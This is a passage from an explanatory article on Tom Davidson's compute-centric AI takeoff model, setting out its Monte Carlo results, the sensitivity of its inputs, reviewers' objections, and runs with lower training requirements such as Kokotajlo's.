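Hardware and software improve only slightly faster five years before full automation than ten years before. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. Davidson thinks world output grows too fast in the model, since the model assumes that the economy uses each new AI as soon as it is available.

The same run can count as a slow takeoff under another definition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains this as AI having a moderate effect on the economy for some years before it has an enormous one. In the Monte Carlo run, the probability of a slow takeoff is 74 percent, apparently by Christiano's definition. A three-year takeoff in Davidson's sense can therefore be slow in Christiano's,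 so it is important to check the definition when someone cites the model in favour of either view.

### Ten years earlier than Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors uses nearly the same distribution of training requirements as the Monte Carlo run but gives a median of 2053, ten years later. Davidson attributes the difference to higher spending, help from weaker AI, and the runtime trade-off. The first two are also the main causes of the best-guess run's earlier date.

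With a fixed requirement of 1e36 FLOP, the best-guess run was only six years earlier than Bio Anchors. The trade-off, which brings the date forward by about five years and was almost certainly missing from the best-guess run, probably explains much of the increase from six years to ten. If so, one might expect the Monte Carlo median to be around 2039, but it is 2043, only a year before the best-guess date of 2044.

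The redraw rule accounts for part of this, since narrower gaps delay full automation. In the post that announced the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates from trying different inputs that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three, if the training requirement stays the same. The narrower gaps shorten the median takeoff by about one year, so they should delay the date by about a year and a half. That leaves two or three years unexplained. The median of many simulations with lopsided input ranges can differ from the result of a single run with every input at its middle value, but Davidson doesn't say how much of the difference comes from this.

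The 2053 figure comes from Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 model, and was no longer her forecast when Davidson published his report. She had moved her median to about 2040, partly because she found Davidson's work persuasive. That was slightly earlier than his model's median of 2043, even though his model adds an acceleration that Bio Anchors lacks.

### Conflicting headline figures

Several pairs of numbers circulate as the model's result.

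| Date | Takeoff | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 2.9 years, often rounded to 3 | Monte Carlo run in Davidson's June 2023 report |
| 2044 | about 5 years | Best-guess run in the same report |
| 2045 | 3.6 years | *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* on the model's website |
| 2040 | 3.5 years | A user's account of the model |

The first two pairs differ because one summarises 10,000 simulations and the other is a single simulation.

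The third pair also comes from a Monte Carlo analysis. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* states that its figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. This condition can't explain the later date, because leaving out the simulations that never finish would move the main run's median earlier, to roughly 2041. The *Description* gives a date for AGI and Davidson's report gives one for full automation, but that difference doesn't explain the later date either, since the main run's medians for the two are only a tenth of a year apart.

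Most likely, the 2045 figure comes from an older or newer set of inputs and nobody updated the text. Other mismatches suggest this too. A footnote on Open Philanthropy's site puts wake-up at 3 percent automation, while the main text of the same report puts it at 6 percent. Davidson's long summary gives about 11 years for the 90th percentile of takeoff, while his table gives 12.5. Neither document says which inputs produced the 2045 figure, so this explanation is a guess. For the main run, 2043 and 2.9 are the better figures to cite because they match the published percentiles.

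The user's figures of 2040 and 3.5 years are even harder to trace. They may come from a single simulation in the playground, since the date is close to the roughly 2039 that the best-guess run would give with the runtime trade-off included. But the takeoff is shorter than the best-guess run's five years, and confirming the source would require the user's exact inputs.

### Davidson's own probabilities

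Davidson adjusts the model's percentiles by eye for things the model leaves out to get his own probabilities, which he describes as "massively in flux". His adjusted figures for the whole economy are similar to the model's in the middle but more spread out.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Davidson's belief, whole economy | Davidson's belief, AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1 years | 0.3 years |
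| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

Davidson makes two changes. The first adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because progress might jump. In the model, AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows, so a very fast takeoff usually needs a narrow gap, but a sudden advance could cross a wide one. He defines a substantial jump as more than ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once, and gives about a 6 percent chance of one somewhere around human-level ability.

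He also lengthens takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for delays in developing and using AI that are not included in the model. This covers ordinary testing and gradual release, but not a deliberate slowdown, such as developers holding back AI for more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

At the median, these changes largely cancel. Making the model's 2.9 years 30 percent longer would give about 3.8, and the extra probability of a very fast takeoff brings it back to three. The agreement between his median and the model's therefore doesn't independently support either. At the 90th percentile, his 20 years is 60 percent longer than the model's 12.5, so he evidently didn't apply the 30 percent as a fixed multiplier.

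The adjustments changed little between the draft and the final report. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a 25 percent chance of takeoff in under a year, 50 percent in under three years and 80 percent in under ten. Ignoring sudden jumps, he put the chance of takeoff in under a year at about 15 percent, the same as in the Monte Carlo run. With a median training requirement of 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, he would have put it at 40 percent.

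The published adjustments cover only the duration, and Davidson gives no corrected version of the 2043 date. His rough view in the same post was that AGI was unlikely by 2030 and probably couldn't be trained by about 2035, but the work had made him more confident that it would arrive by 2060. He argued that AGI would fail to arrive by then only if the world reached 2040 without AI good enough to lead to AGI within another two decades, whether by attracting investment or by speeding up research. Such AI might be much easier to build than AGI. In his report he concludes that AGI will probably arrive later only if the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow, so that no useful assistant arrives early enough to help.

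### From AGI to superintelligence

The takeoff figures stop at full automation. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks, would follow AGI in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. AGI here means an AI that can perform every task without using the runtime trade-off. If extra thinking time allows full automation before anyone trains such an AI, that period starts after full automation.

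His main argument is that the first AGIs would greatly increase the labour available for software research. In an example, he assumes that 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, or once every 40,000 researcher-years. Because the easier discoveries come first, he makes the next doubling 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives:

40,000 × 100 = 4 million researcher-years

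Suppose that training AGI takes 1e32 FLOP over four months. Using a tenth of the same computing power afterwards, at 1e16 FLOP per second for each copy, developers could run 100 million AGIs. If each matched one researcher and they divided the work without loss, the next doubling would take

4 million ÷ 100 million = 0.04 years

This is about two weeks, and Davidson says about a month. AGIs would also need no sleep and might think much faster than people. But 100 million researchers would surely duplicate some of each other's work, and some experiments take months no matter how many researchers there are.

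In the summary of his report, Davidson supports the estimate of superintelligence within a year by saying that AI software already doubles in efficiency about once a year. His simple calculation of takeoff uses a much slower rate for software after wake-up, with a doubling time of 2.2 years. At that rate, the argument would start from slower progress, although the extra labour could still make up for it.

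A single fast doubling wouldn't be enough, so the *Takeoff speeds report* examines whether software could keep improving faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson calls this a software-only singularity. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AGIs. If twice as much research then produces more than one further doubling, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

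Davidson puts the probability of this at about 65 percent. He starts from image-recognition data, which suggest roughly even odds if better software only reduces the computing power needed to run AI. Better software can also make each AGI more capable, which raises his estimate to 85 percent. He then lowers it to 70 percent because researchers need computing power for their experiments and the stock of chips is fixed. He finally lowers it to 65 percent because past software progress may have relied on ever larger computers. New algorithms may have been easy to find mainly because each generation of hardware made new methods worthwhile.

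Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Davidson credits with many of the report's core ideas, commissioned a test of that last possibility that compared the chess programs Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021 with both old and new amounts of computing power. If progress depended on larger computers, Stockfish's advantage should have been greater with more computing power. In Elo points, the standard rating of chess strength, its advantage was smaller, about 800 with the new amount compared with 1,000 with the old. But Stockfish needed about 100 times less computation to match Fritz at the old scale and about 500 times less at the new one. The test settles little because the result depends on which measure is used.

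If a software-only singularity happens, Davidson expects it to improve software by two or three OOMs before it stops. He also expects hardware to be improving quickly by then, because AI would have been helping to design and manufacture chips for years. Software research could still become too difficult or be held up by long training runs. If AGI takes less than 1e28 FLOP to train, there might also be too few chips to run many copies of it. Davidson still expects superintelligence within a year, but this is his judgment after weighing these obstacles. The Monte Carlo run has no milestone for superintelligence and gives no probability for it.

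### The funder's view

Davidson labels the adjusted probabilities as his own beliefs, and his report gives no official Open Philanthropy forecast. People have still argued about what the report shows about the organisation's views.

In late 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of Bio Anchors, claimed in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had badly wrong forecasts of when AI would arrive and how likely it was to destroy humanity. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding and crowded out saner ones, and he asked readers to dispute his account. Some replies discussed whether, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Open Philanthropy had given money or prominence to people who expected AI in less than 30 years.

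Davidson's draft came out two months after ChatGPT. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that the draft's main conclusions must predate ChatGPT, because Open Philanthropy's large investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a long expert review. Another commenter, who had helped engineer the model, said that the basic version existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021. By this account, Davidson spent the following year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results, and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release.

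The first commenter thought two months was far too little time for a large organisation to notice the change in mood, alter its strategy and prepare a report of that quality. That is a reasonable argument against a sudden reversal, though the commenter says they did not observe this report being written. One could still suspect that Open Philanthropy held the report back until short forecasts became respectable.

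The engineer's account is good evidence that a member of Open Philanthropy's staff was working on a faster forecast before ChatGPT, but it doesn't establish what date the spreadsheet gave in 2021. A date close to 2043 would have been well within 30 years, but one employee's model doesn't show how the organisation made its grants. In another reply, a commenter said that many staff had expected AI in less than 30 years and that most of the safety funding was aimed at such scenarios. This was the commenter's impression, and they gave no breakdown of grants to support it.

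Yudkowsky also objects to the method. He thinks the premises of Cotra's forecast were clearly false, so Open Philanthropy was wrong to sponsor and cite it at all. An earlier date from Davidson's model wouldn't answer this objection, because the model takes its distribution of training requirements from the same forecast.

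## Which inputs move the dates and the durations

The AGI training requirement, which the model takes from Bio Anchors, affects takeoff duration more than any other input. Davidson and Epoch AI found this by moving each input from its conservative value to its aggressive one while holding the others fixed. He draws this ranking from the results:

| Rank | Input | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI training requirement | How much effective compute it takes to train AGI |
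| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | How much less it takes to reach 20 percent of cognitive tasks |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | How much faster research goes when the effort doubles |
| 4 | Returns to software research | How much software improves with each doubling of research |
| 5 | Ease of automating AI research | How early AI takes over research compared with other work |
| 6 | Bottlenecks in research | How much the remaining human tasks hold back progress |
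| 7 | Cap on the runtime trade-off | How much training extra thinking time can replace |

Epoch AI calls the test a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Davidson's summary ranks the inputs but gives no effect sizes. The full analysis is in section 7 of his report, in *Part 2*. The Monte Carlo run gives some idea of the scale of the effects. Narrowing the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude shortens the median takeoff by about a year, and letting AI research be much easier to automate than other work shortens it by about another year.

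An input can rank high because the model's results are sensitive to it, or because Davidson is very unsure of its value and gave it a wide range. His range for the training requirement spans many orders of magnitude, while he would be surprised if chip spending after wake-up grew by less than 10 or more than 40 percent a year. None of the investment growth rates are among the seven, probably partly because their ranges are narrower.

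### Why a low training requirement shortens takeoff twice

If AGI is easy to train, the gap between the effective compute needed for 20 percent automation and for AGI can't be very wide. The requirement for 20 percent automation must be above the largest training run so far, which wasn't enough, and below the AGI requirement. If AGI requires 1e36 FLOP and the largest run used 3e24, the gap must be smaller than 11.5 OOMs. (Davidson gives this limit as 7.5, which doesn't match his own figures.) He also thinks a run of 1e27 effective FLOP would fall short of 20 percent, which lowers the limit to nine OOMs. With an AGI requirement of 1e30, the same reasoning would limit the gap to three OOMs.

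If AGI is easy to develop, it also arrives early, when the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. Developers can then cover much of the gap by raising that share. Davidson estimates that they could have raised it by three or four orders of magnitude when he was writing, but that by 2030 they will be able to raise it by only one or two.

Together, the two effects can shorten takeoff from ten years to two and a half in the simple calculation with human effort alone. In that calculation, everything except the share of chips contributes about 0.4 OOMs a year, so a gap of four OOMs takes ten years to cross if the share has already hit its cap. Halving the gap reduces this to five years. If the share can also grow tenfold during takeoff, it covers one of the two OOMs, and the other takes two and a half years.

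The one-at-a-time test probably misses part of the training requirement's effect, because it lowers the requirement while holding the gap fixed, and a low requirement usually comes with a narrower gap. The requirement still ranks first in this test. Its influence is likely even larger in the Monte Carlo run, where the two inputs are correlated and the program redraws gaps that are too wide.

### How research effort becomes progress

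The parallelisation penalty, λ (lambda), describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. The immediate rate of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. Doubling the effort doubles the rate if λ is 1, raises it by 62 percent if λ is 0.7, and raises it by 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

These differences grow with the size of the increase. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 100, progress becomes 100 times faster with no penalty, 25 times faster with λ at 0.7, and 10 times faster with λ at 0.5. The penalty matters little when growth is steady, but takeoff brings sudden increases in effort, first from investment and then from automation. This helps explain why the penalty ranks third.

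The return to software research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson uses 1.25. Changing r has a large effect because software progress speeds up further software progress in two ways, which the *Takeoff speeds report* treats as separate feedback loops. Better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can take over more research tasks, and it lets the same chips run more copies of the AI on tasks it has already taken over.

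In the simpler version of the model without bottlenecks, if AI does a share f of software research, then

growth of research input = (1 − f) × growth of human input + f × growth of effective compute

In the long run, software grows at r times this rate. But software is itself part of effective compute, so its growth s appears on both sides:

s = r × [(1 − f) × h + f × (s + c)]

Here h is the growth of human research and c is the growth of physical computing power. Solving for s gives

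s = r × [(1 − f) × h + f × c] / (1 − r × f)

After wake-up, human research grows at 25 percent a year. Physical computing power grows at about 47 percent at first, which is 22 percent from chip spending plus 25 percent from FLOP per dollar. With these figures, software would grow at the following yearly rates:

| Share of research done by AI | r = 1 | r = 1.25 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% | 38% |
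| 20 percent | 37% | 49% | 63% |
| 40 percent | 56% | 85% | 127% |

When people do all the research, raising r from 1 to 1.25 makes software grow 25 percent faster. When AI does 40 percent of the research, the same change makes software grow 50 percent faster. With r at 1.25, the denominator reaches zero once AI does 80 percent of the research, and from then on growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. The change is less abrupt in the full simulation, because cumulative research takes years to respond and the remaining human tasks slow growth.

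The evidence doesn't narrow r down much. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and derives a return of about 1 from image recognition and about 1.2 from a survey of algorithms by Sherry and Thompson (2021). Data from Grace (2013) initially give about 7, which Davidson cuts to 2.5 and then to 2 because the computers in that study were also getting faster. These figures concern a somewhat different question from the model's 1.25, but a range from 1 to 2 is wide enough to change the later part of takeoff completely.

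Hardware research has a much higher return, about 5.2, yet it isn't among the seven. One likely reason is that developers can run a better algorithm on every existing chip immediately, while a better chip design adds nothing until manufacturers produce the chips, and they sometimes have to build a factory first.

### Which tasks AI takes over first

If AI research is much easier to automate than other work, AI may already be doing most of it by the time it can do 20 percent of the world's tasks. That automation then speeds up progress throughout takeoff, making takeoff shorter. If research is among the hardest work to automate, the speedup comes late and takeoff is longer.

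*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of the draft, gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated late and reasons to expect it early. The review is unsigned, but the *Takeoff speeds report* credits David Schneider-Joseph with suggestions for validating the model and links to this document. The reviewer points out that AI research seems to need deep understanding and creativity, which suggests late automation. But much of it is coding, where a computer can sometimes check the answer and so produce unlimited training data. Researchers can also measure progress on benchmarks, and AI companies have the skill and the incentive to automate their own work first.

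The input ρ (rho) controls how much the remaining human tasks bottleneck output. At Davidson's value of −0.5, unlimited AI labour on half of the research tasks would raise output eightfold, compared with fourfold at −1 and 32-fold at −0.25. ρ has its largest effect in the middle of takeoff, because at 100 percent automation no human tasks are left to limit output.

The *Takeoff speeds report* also uses ρ to answer the objection that the model has a fixed set of tasks, while a real economy keeps inventing new ones. Davidson suggests lowering ρ if you expect many new tasks that AI can't do, so that the remaining human work counts for more, and raising it if you expect AI to create valuable new ways of working. He likes this solution but still worries that a fixed list of tasks is misleading in other ways. Using ρ this way also means that it has to cover several different uncertainties at once,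 and the evidence for any one value is weak.

The cap on the runtime trade-off limits how far extra thinking time can reduce the training needed for full automation. Of the seven inputs, it has the smallest effect on takeoff duration, but turning the trade-off on brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

### Why a wider gap brings full automation forward

If the AGI training requirement stays at 1e36 FLOP, widening the effective FLOP gap makes takeoff start earlier, last longer and end earlier. The wider gap lowers the threshold for 20 percent automation and leaves the threshold for 100 percent unchanged.

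A rough calculation illustrates this. In the best-guess run, effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year before 20 percent automation and about 0.8 a year afterwards. Suppose these speeds applied whatever the gap. Starting from the 3e24 FLOP of the largest run in mid-2022, developers have 11.5 OOMs to cover:

| Effective FLOP gap | Years to 20 percent automation | Takeoff duration | Years to full automation |
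|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 24 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 4 OOMs | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| 6 OOMs | 14 | 7.5 | 21 |

The total distance is the same in every row. With a wider gap, more of it comes after AI has begun to do a substantial share of research, so developers cover more of it at the higher speed. An OOM takes two and a half years before the 20 percent mark and one and a quarter years after it. Each OOM added to the gap therefore makes takeoff one and a quarter years longer and brings full automation forward by the same amount. (The rounded speeds put the middle row at 2046, two years later than the best-guess run.)

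The effect on the date is probably stronger in the model itself. Davidson's rule of thumb is that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three, while in the table the delay equals the shortening. The table leaves out wake-up, when investment speeds up because AI has reached 6 percent of tasks. With a narrow gap, AI reaches 6 percent later, so investment speeds up later. The extra world output from partial automation, which helps pay for larger training runs, also arrives later.

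The labels on the inputs make this easy to misread. Davidson calls a value "aggressive" if it makes takeoff faster, so the aggressive value for the gap is a narrow one. Someone who selects it in the playground to get an earlier AGI date will get a later one. Someone who expects AI to go from modest usefulness to full automation in a year, and expects this soon, needs to combine a narrow gap with another change that brings the date forward, most obviously a lower training requirement.

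### What moves the date

Davidson's summary doesn't rank the inputs by their effect on the full-automation date, but his other results suggest a rough ranking. The AGI training requirement again comes first. Raising it from 1e33 to 1e39 FLOP delays the date by 12 years even when the gap also widens, and the delay would be longer with a fixed gap.

The speed of software progress and the runtime trade-off are the next most important inputs. Most measurements in particular fields show algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson follows Bio Anchors in assuming a longer doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that will train AGI. He estimates that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. The runtime trade-off moves the AGI date by five years, which is the top of this range.

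The rough calculation and Davidson's rule of thumb together suggest that the gap shifts full automation by between one and two years per OOM. Narrowing the gap from four OOMs to one could therefore delay full automation by about four to six years, as much as slow software progress would. Some of these estimates cover an input's whole range and others a single alternative value, so the only reasonably secure part of the ranking is that the training requirement comes first.

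### Schneider-Joseph's objections

Schneider-Joseph thought the importance test could mislead because its results depend on the default values of the inputs it holds fixed. In the software table above, for example, raising r from 1 to 1.25 adds six percentage points to software growth when people do all the research and 29 points when AI does 40 percent of it. The test would therefore find that software returns matter little if its defaults made AI research hard to automate, but with other defaults they might be among the most important inputs.

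He suggested averaging each input's effect over many possible values of the others, and doing the same for pairs of inputs. He also wanted the correlation between each input and the results across all the Monte Carlo simulations. Inputs move together in those simulations (a low training requirement usually comes with a narrow gap, for example), so this correlation, unlike the averages, would not isolate what one input does by itself. The published ranking still comes from moving one input at a time, which makes the order of the middle places hard to trust.

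Three of Schneider-Joseph's other objections are labelled "severity: high". One is about the runtime trade-off, which was off by default in the draft. Davidson had written that experiments supported trading training for thinking time over a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to allow it almost without limit. Schneider-Joseph saw no conflict between theory and experiment, because his own theoretical model allowed at most about three orders of magnitude. Davidson's published estimate is close to that limit, at one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, and the published Monte Carlo run includes the trade-off.

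Schneider-Joseph also objects to treating better algorithms as a constant multiplier on computing power. He cites a comparison in which transformers and LSTM networks perform equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP, and the transformers' advantage grows with more compute. By 1e36 FLOP, the model would miss a factor of about 150, equivalent to about five years of progress at its pace before takeoff. He thinks it may be reasonable to expect an advance of this size every five to ten years. Three more before AGI would raise the error to a factor of several million, which is more than half of the 11.5 orders of magnitude between the largest training run of 2022 and AGI.

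If he is right, algorithms should improve fastest on the hardest tasks, where training runs are largest. He finds signs of this in measurements by Hernandez and Brown (2020) and in some by Dorner (2021), though another set of Dorner's results shows no clear trend. This evidence is suggestive but too weak to support a correction of several million.

The *Takeoff speeds report* comes closest to a reply in a passage on whether software progress depends on larger computers. In its invented example, two algorithms score 100 and 105 on a small computer, and 110 and 200 on one ten times as powerful. Schneider-Joseph describes the same effect, but Davidson is worried about a different period. Davidson's concern is that after AGI, software might improve for a while on a nearly fixed stock of chips, which would make progress slower than past data suggest. Schneider-Joseph's concern is the period before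 AGI, when training runs grow enormously and the effect would make progress faster than the model predicts. Both concerns could be correct. The published model still treats every improvement in algorithms as a multiplier on physical computation.

The same report lists a related problem as an open question. The first algorithm to achieve a new ability often needs far less computation than any earlier algorithm would have, whereas in the model, requirements fall gradually from year to year. Davidson says a better account of software progress might imply that 1e36 FLOP would not have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. That would undermine the definition of the model's most important input.

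Schneider-Joseph's remaining high-severity objection is about the evidence for the gap, which he considers probably the most important input. The gap should measure the distance between the paid tasks that are easiest and hardest for AI. Evidence from a single field, such as the amount of training between a beginner and a champion at Go, doesn't measure that distance. Brain size and language benchmarks can at best set a minimum for the gap. If one source gives a minimum of two OOMs and another a minimum of four, the gap is at least four, but averaging them gives three.

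He also thinks some of these minimums might add up. Suppose the hardest language tasks take four OOMs more training than the easiest, tasks that AI learns by trial and error vary just as much, and trial-and-error learning itself adds another four OOMs. The easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task would then be eight OOMs apart. This matters only if the economy needs both kinds of task. At the speeds in the rough calculation above, an eight-OOM gap would double the best-guess takeoff to ten years and bring full automation forward by five.

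This conclusion seems too strong to draw from a few kinds of training, but the point about averages is sound. Davidson still considers two estimates, about two orders of magnitude from brain size and about five from language models, and settles on four.

If something like the model is right, Schneider-Joseph expects a slower takeoff than it forecasts, because of the wider gap. But he thinks there is a good chance that AGI will come much sooner and faster, through new tricks that the model can't represent. His example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He sees this as a qualitative change that no measure of algorithmic efficiency would capture.

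### What changed in the published version

Davidson's published summary includes several things that Schneider-Joseph had asked for, including an explanation of the gap with Moravec's picture of rising water and a warning in the footnotes that an aggressive value for takeoff can mean a later AGI. Schneider-Joseph also supported two possible changes to the analysis, both of which are in the published model. One lets AI research be much easier to automate than other work, and the other counts the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Schneider-Joseph had doubts about how much the experiments would matter, since researchers can often test a new design at a small fraction of full scale.

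The model still has no delay between developing an AI and using it. Schneider-Joseph objected that this makes runaway growth too easy. If each improvement takes some minimum time to put into use, progress can't become infinitely fast, however good the AI is. He wanted Davidson either to model the delay or to argue that it would shrink towards zero as AGI approached. Davidson answers that he doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, because they don't deal directly with customers and so face fewer regulations and less public distrust. He also allows for some delay in his definition of the gap by counting a task only if organisations could put AI to work on it within a year, which narrows the gap. In his own takeoff estimates, he adds time for further delays, including some in AI research.

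Nobody had checked the model against events when Schneider-Joseph read it. He proposed starting it in 2012 to see whether it would have predicted the following ten years, though he acknowledged that Davidson had partly fitted the inputs to that period. He also suggested looking for the model's earliest surprising and testable prediction, perhaps for around 2027. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists validation as an open question and refers readers to his suggestions.

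## Runs with a lower training requirement

Davidson acknowledges that his median training requirement of 1e36 FLOP is higher than some other people's. He therefore repeated the Monte Carlo run with a distribution centred on about 1e31 FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower. The median date for full automation moved from 2043.3 to 2033.7, and the median takeoff duration fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### The Monte Carlo run centred on 1e31

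| Percentile | Full automation, 1e36 run | Full automation, 1e31 run | Takeoff, 1e36 run (years) | Takeoff, 1e31 run (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2025.7 | 2024.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10th | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| 99th | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28 | 20 |

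At the median, lowering the training requirement by five OOMs saves 9.6 years, or about 1.9 years per OOM. This is close to the two years per OOM in the best-guess runs, where lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 1e33 saves six years. At the best-guess run's pace before takeoff, about 0.4 OOMs a year, five OOMs would take 12.5 years. The saving is smaller than that, probably because a low requirement usually comes with a narrow effective FLOP gap, so people have to make more of the progress toward the requirement without much help from AI.

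The lower requirement brings the arrival date forward by 2.6 years at the 10th percentile, 26 years at the 80th and at least 45 years at the 90th. The earliest dates in the main run were only a few years away, so they couldn't move forward by much. The latest dates tend to come from simulations that combine a high requirement with slow progress, where a single order of magnitude can take many years. The lower requirement therefore removes most of the very late dates. It also raises the chance of full automation before 2030 from about 11 percent to 28 percent, based on interpolation between the published percentiles.

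The lower training requirement affects earlier stages as well as the last one. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page on the model's website, gives a median wake-up year of 2036.6 for the main run. In the 1e31 run, half of the simulations have already reached full automation almost three years before that.

Takeoff is shorter because a low requirement limits the gap and leaves more room to raise the largest run's share of the world's chips. But when takeoff is measured only on AI research tasks, the median falls much less, from 4.3 years to 3.7, and the 10th percentile rises slightly, from 1.6 years to 1.7. Davidson doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is that AGI that takes little computation to train arrives when the world has fewer chips to run it on.

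In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson says that if his median training requirement were 1e31, he would personally put 40 percent on a takeoff of under a year, 70 percent on under three years and 90 percent on under ten. Interpolating in the table gives about 29, 68 and 93 percent. As with the main run, his largest adjustment is to add roughly ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year.

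### Kokotajlo's run

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote most of that post's description of the framework, tried an even lower requirement when the playground opened in January 2023. He was then working on forecasting and dangerous-capability evaluations at OpenAI, from which he resigned in 2024, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Almost two years before the playground opened, he had written a story about how the next five years would go if AI arrived on his median timeline. He wanted to see whether Davidson's model would produce a similar future if he used his own inputs.

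He loaded the best-guess preset and changed three settings, the last two of which he called optional:

| Input | Preset | Kokotajlo's value | His reason | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | 1e36 FLOP | 3e29 FLOP | It was his median when he wrote the story | Earlier |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 2.5 | It fits the data on algorithms better | Earlier |
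| Effective FLOP gap | 10,000 times | 100 times | A lower requirement probably means a narrower gap | Later |

In the resulting simulation, AI automates 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026. Runaway growth, which Kokotajlo calls the singularity, begins in mid-2028. This was close enough to his expectations that he tentatively adopted it as part of the story.

Davidson halved the figure derived from image-recognition data, and the second change reverses this. Kokotajlo recommended 2.5 regardless of the training requirement, but told readers to look at Davidson's reasons and decide for themselves.

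The third change narrows the gap from four OOMs to two, which delays full automation but makes the scenario more consistent with what AI could do in mid-2022. If AGI takes 3e29 FLOP and the gap stays at four OOMs, AI can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks after a training run of 3e25 FLOP. That is only ten times the largest run of mid-2022, and Davidson thinks even a run of 1e27 FLOP would fall short of 20 percent. With a gap of two OOMs, the threshold rises to 3e27 FLOP.

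Kokotajlo doesn't give the date after each separate change, so the contribution of the training requirement has to be estimated. His run finishes about 15 and a half years before the best-guess date of 2044. His requirement is 6.5 OOMs lower, and in Davidson's best-guess runs, each OOM changes the date by about two years:

6.5 OOMs × 2 years per OOM = 13 years

Davidson's runs also narrow the gap as the requirement falls, so the 13 years saved include the delay from a narrower gap. If the gap had stayed at four OOMs, the lower requirement alone would have saved more than 13 years. The remaining two or three years of the shift roughly match the effect of doubling the software returns, which the *Takeoff speeds report* puts at about three years. The lower requirement probably explains nearly the whole shift, while the other two changes largely cancel.

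The estimate extrapolates well below 1e33, the lowest requirement in Davidson's comparison, but Kokotajlo's other playground results are consistent with it. With a requirement of 1e30, he got a date of 2029, which became 2027 when he set software returns to 2.5. With 1e35, the same change moved the date from 2044 to 2033. The second pair is harder to interpret because 2044 is the best-guess date for 1e36. He had modified the preset scenarios, so other inputs may have differed.

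Kokotajlo took the most important input, the 3e29 training requirement, from the beliefs behind his story. The match between the run's date and the story's therefore mainly shows that those beliefs fit together in a more detailed model, and is not evidence of whether 3e29 is right.

One commenter on the draft thought the chips needed to run AGI would slow everything down. In their example, a single AGI does the work of ten very capable people and needs 250 machines, each with 16 accelerators at $25,000 apiece. The hardware costs $100 million, or $10 million per person replaced. Someone replied that in the model's default settings, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than running one for a working year of 250 eight-hour days.

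This answer is much weaker at Kokotajlo's requirement. Suppose running one AGI still takes 1e16 FLOP per second. A working year then takes about 7e22 FLOP, and the computation used for training could run this many AGIs for a year:

3e29 ÷ 7e22 ≈ 4 million

At 1e36, the same calculation gives about 14 trillion AGIs. Four million AGIs would greatly outnumber the people working on AI software but couldn't replace everyone in the world who does cognitive work. With a low requirement, AI research could therefore be fully automated some time before the rest of the economy, unless better software and more chips quickly supplied the additional AGIs needed.

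### The argument over the right value

A commenter on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* thought Davidson's default training requirement of 1e36 FLOP was far from what most people in AI safety believed. The commenter estimated that the middle 70 percent of safety researchers would put the requirement between 1e29 and 1e33 FLOP. If the researchers' estimates followed a bell curve on a log scale, only about one in 200 would choose 1e36 or higher.

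The commenter described this range as a belief and had no survey to support it. Even an accurate survey would only measure opinion in one field. But the commenter asked only that Open Philanthropy find out why it disagreed with safety researchers and spend at least some of its budget on the assumption that the researchers were right.

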